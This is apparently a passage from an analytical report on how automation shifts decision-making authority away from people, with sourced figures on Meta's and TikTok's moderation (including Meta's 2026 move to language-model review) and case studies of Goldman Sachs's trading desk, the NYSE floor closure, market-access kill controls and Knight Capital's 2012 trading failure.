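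If Meta removes the post, the user who posted it can appeal. The median time to decide these appeals was 0.9 hours across Facebook and Instagram. Meta says it uses human reviewers for appeals but does not say how many a person decides. A user who loses may be able to go to the Oversight Board, an independent body that judges selected cases from Meta's platforms, or to a dispute settlement body certified under EU law.

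Someone who thinks the post is illegal can also send Meta a legal notice. A reviewer then checks the post against Meta's rules and, if it passes, against the law of the country concerned.

The thresholds in this system affect both jobs and authority. In a hypothetical example, software removes any post it rates at least 95% likely to break a rule, and reviewers decide on the 60,000 posts a day rated between 90% and 95%. If engineers lower the removal threshold to 90%, software makes those decisions instead. At a minute each, they are a day's work for 150 reviewers. If the engineers leave the threshold alone and the number of posts rises, the company would hire more reviewers.

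### What a reviewer could decide

A reviewer who opened the Milan post decided whether it stayed up, but had little discretion in making that decision. The reviewer had to judge the post under Facebook's Community Standards, which are written rules that apply worldwide. Meta regularly audits random samples of decisions by reviewers and by its software, and measures both against its expectations for enforcement. By that standard, a reviewer who leaves a post up because they think a rule gives a silly result has made an error.

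Accuracy scores helped enforce the written rules. The Verge reported in 2019 that moderators at a Phoenix site run by Cognizant, another vendor, had an accuracy target of 95%. If an auditor checks 50 of a reviewer's decisions, a third disagreement lowers the score from 96% to 94%, which could put the reviewer below target. Reviewers therefore have a good reason to guess what the auditor will think.

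Much of the authority over posts therefore belonged to the people who wrote and interpreted the policies, even when a person settled every doubtful case. This weakens the claim that replacing reviewers with software takes a great deal of power away from people in general. It does take some away, because no written rule can list every threat. Whether the Milan caption is a joke, for example, depends on who the politician is and what happened in the city that week. Reviewers were most likely to have real authority in such cases, if they had the time and local knowledge.

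### Reviewers at home in 2020

In March 2020, Facebook, YouTube and other platforms sent most of their reviewers home because of the coronavirus pandemic. Within weeks, software took over many of the decisions those reviewers had been making. Headcount changed little, because Facebook kept paying contract reviewers who could not do the work from home.

YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, up from about 6.1 million in the previous three months. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to about 325,000. The share of appeals that succeeded also rose, from roughly 25% to roughly 50%, which would not be expected if only the number of removals had changed. YouTube had expected something like this, and said it had chosen to remove too much rather than leave harmful videos up.

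Facebook's removals of hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million between the first and second quarters, which the company attributed partly to better detection in several languages. But on Instagram, removals of posts about suicide and self-injury fell from about 1.3 million to about 275,000, and the company said it had acted on fewer posts because it had fewer reviewers. Facebook's appeal figures for the second quarter are of little use for checking errors, because the company often could not offer a second review and only let users register their disagreement.

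In 2020, software could quickly replace reviewers in some categories of content but not in others, and wrong removals seem to have become more common where it replaced them. The same division by category appears in Meta's figures five years later.

### Facebook's removals in the EU, January to June 2025

Meta removed 23,800,120 posts, comments and similar items from Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025. Software made 19,339,681 of those removals, or 81%. These figures exclude advertisements, accounts and Facebook Marketplace listings.

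| Reason for removal | Removals | Automated share | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 55% |
| Restricted goods and services | 1,612,707 | 71% | 39% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 16% |
| Everything | 23,800,120 | 81% | 35% |
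| Everything except spam | 12,856,509 | 66% | 36% |

Nearly half of all removals were spam, and software made almost all of those. Without spam, the automated share drops to 66%. Few people would consider automated spam removal an important loss of human authority, so 66% is probably the better summary. The rows for bullying and violence are more informative than either figure. In those two categories, people still made more than four in five removals.

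The automated share also depends on the kind of decision, so a single figure quoted for "Meta's moderation" covers only one kind. Software made 97% of the 108.7 million account terminations, 52% of the Marketplace removals and all 893,650 decisions to stop someone from earning money on a particular post. Meta says human reviewers handled every legal notice except duplicates, to which it applied the original human decision.

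The 81% automated share covers only removals, not all case decisions. People made about 4.46 million of the removals, or some 24,600 a day. By the headcount formula, that work would occupy 62 reviewers at one minute per removal, or about 310 at five minutes. Meta lists 2,733 reviewers for EU languages other than Spanish and Portuguese, but they also handle Instagram, advertisements, listings and appeals, and they review many posts that they then leave up. Users sent 653,888 legal notices, of which about 527,000 led to neither a removal nor a restriction, which gives an idea of how many such decisions there are. Counting every human decision to leave something up would lower the automated share, while counting every post that a classifier scanned and left alone would raise it to nearly 100%.

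*Trading nuance for scale?* analyzed 439 million moderation decisions that eight very large platforms filed in the EU's public database and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically. Meta's high automated share is therefore not unusual.

### Appeals and errors

In the table above, appeals succeeded more often in several of the categories where software removed most of the content. More than half of the appeals over nudity succeeded, compared with about one in six over violence. One explanation is that software makes more mistakes than reviewers do. Another is that a reviewer who hears an appeal against another reviewer's decision applies the same written rule and reaches the same result, whether or not the rule suits the case. Either or both could explain the figures. The figures also mix periods slightly, since some appeals concern removals from before January 2025.

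Meta measures accuracy by its automation overturn rate, the percentage of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For Facebook posts in particular languages, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with Spanish at 20.6% and Italian at 23.1%. Since every listed language is above 4.1%, the combined figure must include large amounts of other material, possibly including content without any language.

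A low overturn rate, like a low override rate, does not establish that the decisions were accurate. Meta notes that some of the posts it restores were not removed in error, and that some wrongly removed posts are not restored. The overturn rate is 6.4% for Estonian, which has three reviewers, and 6.3% for Irish, which has none. The software may be accurate in these languages, users may seldom appeal, or nobody may be able to recognize a valid appeal.

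Outside bodies have little power to reverse these decisions. Dispute settlement bodies ruled on 491 Facebook cases in the half-year and decided against Meta in 295 of them, but Meta reports implementing the decisions in only 32% of disputes. The European Commission has also provisionally found that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions does not comply with the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

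Some error rates look better because of their denominator. Meta states in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Since 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million, the claim is compatible with a very large number of wrong removals. Readers also can't tell from it what fraction of *removals* were wrong, which a user whose post was removed would want to know.

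### Who found the post and who decided

Platforms often publish a "proactive rate", the percentage of removed items that they found before any user reported them. Meta, for example, says it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The rate measures how items were found, not whether software or a person decided to remove them. A classifier may find an advertisement and send it to a person, who removes it.

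The table below divides 100 invented removals by who found the post and who removed it.

| | Software removed it | A person removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Software found it | 15 | 70 |
| A user reported it | 5 | 10 |

Software found 85 of the 100 posts but removed only 20, so the proactive rate is 85% and the automated share is 20%. If a company then let its software remove the 70 posts that people had been checking, the automated share would rise to 90% and the proactive rate would still be 85%. The proactive rate can therefore stay the same while decisions move from people to software.

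### TikTok's moderators

TikTok's reports allow a rough comparison over time.

| Period | Moderators for the EU | Automated share of removals |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6,287 (October to December) | 62% |
| January to June 2024 | 6,354 | 80% |
| July to December 2025 | 3,674 | 93.8% |
| January to June 2026 | 3,738 | 94.1% |

The first two headcounts come from Euronews (2024). The first two shares, which refer to videos, come from EMARKETER's *TikTok transparency report reveals its EU content moderation efforts*. Social Media Today gives the share for late 2025. Its later report on TikTok's August 2026 update gives the 2026 figures, including a rise of 64 moderators from the previous half-year. The 3,674 figure is calculated from that rise.

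Between 2023 and the first half of 2024, the human share of removals fell from 38% to 20% while the number of moderators rose by 1%, so the two moved in opposite directions, but only barely. In April 2024, TikTok said that automated technology accounted for a large majority of its moderation decisions and, in the same passage, that it was "continuing to invest in local moderation" with more than 6,000 moderators (TikTok, 2024). The number of moderators had fallen to 5,807 by the end of December 2024, according to Social Media Today, and was 42% below its peak by the second half of 2025, so jobs and the human share were then moving in the same direction.

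Removal volumes are harder to compare. TikTok removed about 22 million items in the first half of 2024, and TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives 27.8 million for the first half of 2025, but the figure for the next six months is 112 million. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok's EU audience grew by only 8 million between those two half-years, to 178 million, so most of the jump must have another cause, such as better detection or a change in what TikTok counts. People made about 6.1 million removals in the first half of 2026, compared with perhaps 4.4 million two years earlier, when TikTok had 2,600 more moderators. Each moderator may now work much faster, but the two figures are not comparable if the later total covers kinds of content that the earlier one left out.

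TikTok's accuracy claims have a similar problem. It reported that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025. For the second half, it said that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions had been "confirmed as correct", but did not make clear who confirmed them. If 2.4% of its roughly 105 million automated removals were wrong, TikTok removed about 2.5 million items in error over those six months.

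EU law does not prevent cuts of this size. Asked about TikTok, Virkkunen (2025) explained in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the Digital Services Act does not specify what resources a platform must devote to moderation and allows automated moderation. The Act does require platforms to enforce their rules diligently and to let users complain.

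Since February 2026, the DSA has required platforms to report in a common format with common categories, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes. Until then, each company used its own labels. An analyst can now compare Meta with TikTok, and either company's successive 2026 reports with each other, but should check that Meta's 81% for early 2025 counts the same things as a share in the new format before comparing the two.

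### Language models take over the review queue

The 81% figure predates Meta's latest change, since it covers a system of matching software and older classifiers. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems, built on large language models, to detect and remove posts, and would rely less on outside vendors. The Financial Times reported in June that language models had already replaced about half of all human review requests, and that Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

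Accounts of that report differ on when Meta reached the halfway point. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, while heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* says only that the models have already replaced half. A later date is more plausible. Meta's integrity report of March 2026 describes the company as testing these systems in the third quarter of 2025 and only beginning to deploy them, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published the same day, says the company is "experimenting" with them. Meta would be unlikely to describe the systems this way if they had already taken over half of its review queue, unless it wished to play down the change.

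Half of human review requests is also less than half of all moderation decisions, because software was already making most removals before language models came into use. The next table applies the reported percentages to Facebook's EU removals from early 2025. It assumes, unrealistically, that the models replace people evenly in every category.

| Reason for removal | Automated share in early 2025 | If models replace half of human removals | If models replace 90% |
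|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 81% | 91% | 98% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 75% | 95% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 57% | 91% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 56% | 91% |

The total rises by only ten points at the halfway stage, but the same change would mean that people no longer made most of the decisions about bullying and violence. These categories also depend most on context, so an analyst who follows only the total would miss most of the important change.

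### Fewer mistakes, or more of them

Meta says that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more real violations. In March, it had reported that its systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation found over twice as much violating material as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If both results hold, the gains must vary widely between areas, and in some the models may be no better than people or even worse. The figures come from Meta's own tests, and Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the published accounts do not explain how Meta ran them, what it counted as an error or which languages it included, and that nobody has verified the results independently.

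Meta employees gave the Guardian a different account in November 2026. According to *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, Știrile ProTV's detailed Romanian summary of the article, they said the systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often remove material that should stay up. They also said users were finding it much harder to reach a person who could correct a mistake. Insiders had earlier told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta disputed.

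Both sides could be right, because a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer errors. If reviewers make 100 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions and a model makes 87, the model makes more mistakes in total once it checks more than about 15% more posts than the reviewers did. If its low cost leads the company to check 1,300 posts instead of 1,000, it makes about 113 mistakes. A model with a low average error rate could also do very well on English scams and badly on Arabic satire. And a fault in a shared model can affect every similar post until someone notices, while one reviewer's mistake affects only the posts that reviewer handles. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrong removals, according to the company's integrity report.

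There is little independent evidence on moderation errors. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. Several outlets attribute all of them to Meta, but Infobae, citing a description of the group's report, puts 514 on Meta's platforms, more than twice the 210 recorded there in all of 2025. These are only the cases one organization documented, and they do not establish that each removal was wrong or that AI caused it. The group had evidence of a reply in 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, but did not know whether a person had written the replies.

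A planted-error test would help settle the disagreement. The models and a group of experienced reviewers would judge the same mix of harmless and violating posts in several languages. Meta says it already compares its models with its most experienced reviewers before using them, so it presumably has much of the material needed. Publishing the results by language and category would answer the employees' main complaint.

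### Who writes the rules and who can stop the system

Meta says that people still write its policies and design, train and evaluate its AI systems. It says that they will also make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account, and decide when to inform the police. Sorted by the procedure used for Cigna, authority at Meta in 2026 looks roughly like this:

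| Decision | Kind | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What the Community Standards forbid | Rule-setting | Meta's policy staff and executives |
| Whether a model is good enough to use | Rule-setting | Meta's engineers and policy staff |
| Whether a copy of a known violation comes down | Case decision | Software |
| Whether a doubtful post comes down | Case decision | Increasingly language models |
| Whether a disabled account returns | Case decision, on appeal | People, according to Meta |
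| Whether to correct or switch off a faulty system | Stopping power | Meta's engineers |

There is good evidence that senior executives control the rules. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reports that in January 2025 Meta limited automated enforcement to severe violations such as drugs and terrorism, and decided to review lesser ones only when users reported them. Meta also dropped some restrictions on speech about immigrants, women and transgender people. A small group of executives reduced what the software did across whole categories. More recently, managers told staff to stop using Google's Gemini model for moderation and switch to Meta's own model, Muse Spark, and neither this decision nor the earlier one needed the reviewers' agreement.

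Keeping the promise about appeals would take fairly few people. Facebook received 3.8 million complaints about terminated accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025. At five minutes each, about 380 people could handle them in 125 working days. If Meta published how many people do this work and how long they spend on each appeal, outsiders could judge whether the reviewers have real authority over the appeals or only sign off on them.

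Some evidence suggests that the control is weaker than the table implies. One employee told the Guardian that they tried to raise a problem with a moderation team and found that Meta had dissolved it. Employees also described systems with thousands of constantly changing parameters that even insiders cannot follow. An executive can switch off such a system but may not know there is a reason to. Some employees suggested that the opacity suits Meta because it can blame the software for controversial political decisions. Meta rejects claims of political bias and says the same rules apply to everyone.

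Automation has also reached decisions broader than those about single posts. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reports that NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments it carries out before launching new features or changing its algorithms. People had previously done nearly all of these reviews, which cover decisions such as changes to how users may share content. Someone at Meta still proposes each change, but if software approves most of them, people will no longer check much of this part of rule-setting.

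Meta trained the models partly on earlier decisions by human reviewers in appeals, according to heise online. As the models replace reviewers, there will be fewer new decisions to train and test them on, unless the specialist team that Meta says it will strengthen can supply enough.

### Whether automation came before the job cuts

Meta began using AI to filter violent extremist content in 2017, the year of the hiring pledge. For the next several years it added both reviewers and software. The large cuts came about eight years later.

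In 2025, Meta ended a contract with Telus, a Canadian company that had moderated posts for it in Barcelona since 2018. The Spanish union CCOO said this affected 2,059 workers, according to *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai based on Bloomberg's reporting. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Rối loạn bên trong bộ phận kiểm duyệt nội dung của Meta* reports that Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, in May 2026. Those cuts went far beyond moderation, and the company presented them as a way to offset other investments. By November, employees were describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The job losses included both contractors and full-time employees who handled the harder cases. Meta has not published a total, so it is not known how far headcount has fallen since early 2025.

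| | Large-scale automation | Job cuts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, older software | From 2017 | 2025 | About eight years |
| TikTok in the EU | 62% of removals in 2023, 80% by mid-2024 | Second half of 2024 | About a year |
| Meta, language models | Testing in late 2025, deployment from March 2026 | During 2026 | Months |

Meta used moderation software throughout the eight years before the 2025 job cuts, but it kept hiring reviewers because the volume of posts and the range of prohibited material grew. The headcount formula would predict this when volume grows faster than automation. It is less clear why the growth in jobs ended. Language models cannot explain the Barcelona cuts if Meta only started testing them later that year. The rule change of January 2025 may have contributed, since reviewers have fewer cases when the company stops looking for minor violations. Meta said that ending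 the Telus contract did not reduce its moderation capacity, which would fit with moving the work elsewhere. In that case, some of the jobs lost in Spain may have reappeared in another country.

The shorter gap for language models has a more mechanical cause, the timing of vendor contracts. According to heise online, the first people to lose their jobs will be contractors whose companies' contracts are not renewed. A vendor's staff may therefore keep their jobs for months after a model has taken over most of their decisions, until the contract ends. Any cuts in 2027 may reflect decisions that Meta moved to software in 2026.

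## Stock trading desks: few jobs left, and what the remaining people control

Meta is still cutting reviewers, so it is too early to know what the people who remain will control. The investment bank Goldman Sachs went through a similar change on its main stock trading desk years ago. Nearly all the traders have gone, and software handles their orders. Two of the bank's executives have given figures in public.

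### Two counts of Goldman's traders

MIT Technology Review reports that Goldman Sachs's US cash equities desk in New York, which bought and sold ordinary shares for large clients, had 600 traders in 2000 and two by early 2017. Trading programs did the rest of the work, supported by 200 computer engineers. Marty Chavez, then the bank's deputy chief financial officer, described the change in a talk at Harvard. In April 2018, Goldman's president, David Solomon, gave different numbers at a conference in California, saying the bank had once had 500 people "making markets in stocks" and now had three (Bloomberg, 2018).

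Neither account explains the difference, but the two men may have been counting different groups at different times. Making a market means quoting prices at which the firm itself will buy or sell, which a trader who only carries out clients' orders may not do, so Solomon's 500 could be part of Chavez's 600. Chavez's figure is for 2000, when the desk was at its largest, while Solomon spoke of "15-20 years ago", or 1998 to 2003. Both men were also giving round numbers in a talk. The number of traders fell by 99.7% on one account and 99.4% on the other, so the disagreement hardly affects the result.

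Counting the engineers makes a much bigger difference. Chavez's account does not give the number of engineers who supported the desk in 2000, so the table below uses three assumptions.

| Who counts | 2000 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders only | 600 | 2 | −99.7% |
| Traders and engineers, if there were no engineers in 2000 | 600 | 202 | −66% |
| Traders and engineers, if there were 50 in 2000 | 650 | 202 | −69% |
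| Traders and engineers, if there were 150 in 2000 | 750 | 202 | −73% |

Counting the engineers, the desk lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of its jobs. The engineers belong in the headcount because they now do much of the work that determines how the bank trades. The ratio was about three traders to one engineer, close to that in currency trading, where Chavez said the bank had consistently found that one engineer could replace four traders.

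Even 202 is probably too low. Finextra reported in 2005 that Goldman had dismissed about 30 stock traders and moved more of their work to "sales traders", who help clients choose between trading electronically and using the desk. Sales traders handle clients' trades, but neither executive's count seems to include them. Some of the 200 engineers may also have worked for other desks, which would lower the total. Nobody has published how many of the bank's 9,000 engineers, about a third of its staff, work on shares.

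The 2005 report also includes an early estimate of automation from Goldman's co-head of equities, who said that about half of its clients' trades and trading decisions already bypassed the bank's traders. Thirty dismissals are only 5% of a desk of 600, so either jobs lagged well behind automation or many traders had left before 2005. The bank also had another reason to cut jobs, since its second-quarter trading revenue had fallen 22% from a year earlier.

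Goldman is also only one bank, and some of the lost jobs may have reappeared at hedge funds and specialist trading firms, which employ people who do related work. The figures are good evidence about Goldman's desk but weaker evidence about stock traders in general.

### What the programs decide

A client who wants to sell 100,000 shares has already made the most important decision. The old desk's traders chose the price, the timing, the exchange and how many pieces to split the order into. They might also have decided whether the bank should buy the shares itself.

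The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) distinguishes algorithms that decide what to buy or sell from algorithms that carry out decisions already made. The Goldman programs that replaced the 600 traders were mostly of the second kind, so the authority the traders lost, though large, was mainly over how to carry out trades.

Knight Capital, a US broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012, sent orders to exchanges through a program, or router, called SMARS. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how SMARS received a "parent" order from another part of Knight's platform, checked how many shares were available on each exchange, and sent out one or more smaller "child" orders. If a client's 100,000-share order goes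 out in 500 pieces of 200, the router makes 500 decisions about size, timing and venue for the client's one.

The table sorts the decisions on a desk of this kind.

| Decision | Kind | In 2000 | After automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which shares to sell for a client | Case decision | The client | The client, or the client's own software |
| How to split the order | Case decision | A trader | Software |
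| Price, moment and exchange | Case decision | A trader | Software, within limits |
| How to handle an unusually large order | Case decision | A trader | Often still a person |
| Which programs may run | Rule-setting | Did not arise for most orders | Managers and engineers |
| Capital and risk limits | Rule-setting | Managers | Managers |
| When to halt trading | Stopping power | Managers | People, and automatic limits that people set |

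People now make almost none of the trading decisions, but the trades they handle bring in a much larger share of revenue. Coalition, a research firm that tracks investment banks, estimated that electronic trades brought in nearly 45% of revenue from cash equities trading around 2017, according to MIT Technology Review. More than half therefore came from trades that people still handled in some way. Unless Goldman was very unlike its competitors, people other than its two remaining traders must have been involved in such trades.

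Quantitative funds, which buy and sell according to statistical models, also leave the choice of shares to software. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, studied a simple strategy of this type, which sets the holding of each share by a formula:

Weight of share i today = −(1 ÷ N) × (return of share i, k days ago − average return of all N shares, k days ago)

With k set to one day, the minus sign means that the strategy buys shares that did worse than average yesterday and sells short those that did better, in the expectation that some of the movement will reverse. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes a profit if the price falls. Suppose four shares returned +4%, +1%, −1% and −4% yesterday, so the average was zero. The weights are −1%, −0.25%, +0.25% and +1%. With $100 million on each side, the fund sells short $80 million of the first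 share and $20 million of the second, and buys $20 million of the third and $80 million of the fourth.

People at such a fund decide whether to use the formula, and they choose the list of N shares, the one-day delay and the $100 million, but nobody there chooses any of the four shares. They have strategic control if they also watch the results and can withdraw the money in time.

### The New York floor closes

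If traders' decisions on individual trades had become a formality, removing the traders would not have affected prices. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) provided a rare test of this in 2020. It was the only one of 13 registered US exchanges that still used human floor traders. After several employees tested positive for the coronavirus, its parent company announced on 18 March that it would close the floor. The exchange reopened the floor with restrictions on 26 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020).

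Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared NYSE shares with similar shares on Nasdaq, a fully electronic exchange, before and after floor trading stopped on 23 March 2020. The pandemic disrupted every market that month, so they used difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect of the closure by subtracting the change on Nasdaq from the change on the NYSE. For example, if a measure of error rose from 100 to 150 on the NYSE and from 100 to 146 on Nasdaq, the method would attribute four points of the NYSE increase to the closure.

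Pricing errors in NYSE shares rose by 2–6% after the closure, relative to the Nasdaq shares, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works. A typical error of 10 cents, for example, would grow to about 10.2 to 10.6 cents. Spreads, the gaps between buying and selling prices, also widened.

The study assumes that, apart from the floor closure, the pandemic affected both groups of shares equally. That could be wrong if, for example, the NYSE companies in the sample were more exposed to lockdowns. The researchers could partly guard against this because the floor reopened in two different partial stages, so they could examine what each stage restored. They concluded that people meeting in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch also pointed out that giving a floor broker some latitude in how to buy or sell improves the client's result.

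Other evidence from 2020 is more mixed. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reports an NYSE study that found floor traders narrowed spreads and saved investors millions of dollars a day. The exchange advertises its floor, so it had an interest in that result. The same article reports that the NYSE had not lost a significant share of trading while the floor was closed, so customers evidently did not think the difference was worth switching exchanges for.

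The floor traders therefore had some authority, in the sense that prices were different when they were absent. That authority was modest, and the exchange could operate without them for two months. A bank would probably expect a similarly small loss from replacing most of its traders, which helps explain why so many banks did so.

### Rules on who must be able to stop a program

Banks have commercial reasons to keep control of their trading programs, and regulators also require them to. In the United States, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for clients, trade with their own money or let a client send orders under the broker's identification.

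The rule requires automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange. They must stop orders that would take a client or the broker past a preset limit on credit or capital, orders whose price or size looks wrong, and orders that appear to be duplicates. According to the SEC's staff, brokers must also restrict their trading systems to authorized people and make sure surveillance staff receive reports immediately after each trade. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

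*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires brokers to keep these limits under their "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. If a hedge fund sends its orders through a bank, the bank has to set the limits on those orders, even though the fund decides what to trade.

The EU's regulation goes further into who does what:

| Stage | What an EU firm must do |
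|---|---|
| Before a program runs | A person whom senior management has designated authorizes it, and the firm records who made each material change and who approved it |
| At launch | The firm limits the number of shares traded, the value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of exchanges |
| While it trades | The trader in charge and an independent risk team both monitor it, with alerts within five seconds of a problem |
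| After too many repeated executions | The system shuts itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on |
| In an emergency | The firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange |
| Each year | The firm tests its systems and controls at twice the highest volume of the previous six months |

EU rules use the term "kill functionality" for a trading firm's emergency power to cancel all its orders at once. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, advised in 2017 that firms must have this power but need not build a single button that covers every product and client. Compliance staff must be in constant contact with whoever can use the power, or be able to use it themselves. The risk team must also have enough authority to challenge the traders.

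These rules put most of the human decisions before trading starts. A person chooses the limits, and software applies them to each order too quickly for anyone to review it. This fits Baum and Laux's anticipatory role. The shut-off after repeated executions is an exception. A program that had been trading by default stops without anyone having to notice a fault, and it can restart only if a person allows it.

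A firm can cancel only the orders that the market has not yet filled. Once another trader has accepted an order, the firm owns the shares or owes them, and cancelling the rest does not change that. A firm that uses its kill functionality ten minutes late can still have a very large position to sell.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight had these obligations and formally had people in charge, so its failure on 1 August 2012 helps show whether such rules produce real control. The account below follows the SEC's order, which Knight accepted in a settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

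The NYSE was starting a program for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on a function named Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

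From 27 July, a technician copied the new code to the eight SMARS servers in stages but missed one. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had its counter, so it kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were full, but that information never reached SMARS.

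Knight received 212 small orders that the old code handled. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, owed about $3.15 billion of others, and lost more than $460 million.

Staff had several chances to prevent or limit this.

| When | What happened | What could have stopped it |
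|---|---|---|
| 2003 and 2005 | Knight left Power Peg on the servers, then moved its counter | Deleting the old code, or testing it after the change |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed one server | A second technician checking the work |
| 8:01 to 9:30 a.m., 1 August | An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled" | Someone reading the e-mails as warnings |
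| Market open | Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account | An automatic halt linked to the account's limit |
| During the 45 minutes | Technicians removed the new code from the seven working servers | Instructions on when to disconnect the system |

Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the system was still trading. They thought the new code was at fault and removed it, which made the problem worse because Power Peg then responded on all eight servers. Knight had no written procedure telling them to disconnect the system first, and the SEC specifically faulted the firm for this.

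The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. Knight's main monitoring screen did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where these positions came from.

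A person watching the trades could have done little alone. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions, long and short together, in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. A warning at the EU's five-second deadline would have come after about $12 million of positions had built up. If a person had then taken three minutes to confirm the problem and halt trading, more than $400 million would have been added. These figures are rough because the pace probably changed as more servers began to use the old code.

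People at Knight had the formal right to halt the system throughout, but very little practical ability to do so after the market opened at 9:30. They could have stopped it much more easily in the hour and a half before, when the e-mails were already arriving and the fault had not yet cost anything. Having one technician check another's work, or connecting a limit to the order system, would have helped much more than adding staff to watch the screen.

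Knight's managers believed the firm was complying with the rule. Its compliance staff had reviewed the controls and concluded that they met the rule, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive signed the annual certificate without noticing that it mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk mistakenly kept using test data for its automatic price quotes. The firm fixed that problem but did not consider whether other systems had similar faults. An analyst who relied on certificates and policies would have recorded Knight as a firm with strong human control.

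Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule. Weak controls have persisted since. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reports in the 2026 findings of its *Market Access Rule* that some firms set unreasonable capital thresholds for trading desks, some relied on outside vendors' tools without understanding how the controls worked, and some let a trading venue set their financial limits unilaterally. In the last case, the broker still has formal authority over the limits but the venue has the real authority, much as SCHUFA's score effectively determined the outcome of loans that a bank formally refused. FINRA's list covers what examiners found, not a sample of all firms, so it does not show how common these failures are.

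The best available test would be a drill in which a firm runs a deliberately faulty program in a copy of its trading system, without warning the staff on duty, and times how long they take to halt it. The EU's annual tests cover part of this, because firms must check their business continuity plans, including arrangements for shutting down a program. A drill would also test whether someone recognizes the fault quickly enough, which did not happen at Knight.

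### August 2007 and the rule against overriding

In August 2007, managers of quantitative funds had days to react, and many did. Their individual decisions were sensible, but those decisions seem to have increased the funds' combined losses.

From 7 to 9 August, several of the most successful funds lost money at a rate that was almost impossible according to their models, even though the overall stock market barely moved on the first two days. According to *Wall Street Journal* reports collected by Khandani and Lo, a large fund at Renaissance Technologies, a firm known for its computer models, had lost 8.7% for the month to date, and a Highbridge fund had lost 18%. A Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Much of the price movement reversed on 10 August.

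Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell their holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Other funds held similar shares because they used similar methods, so the selling lowered the prices of shares they owned and raised the prices of shares they had sold short. These other funds then reduced their own positions, which caused more losses elsewhere. Those that had cut their risk missed part of the recovery on the 10th. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records. They inferred all of this from fund returns and a simulated strategy, and they call their explanation tentative.

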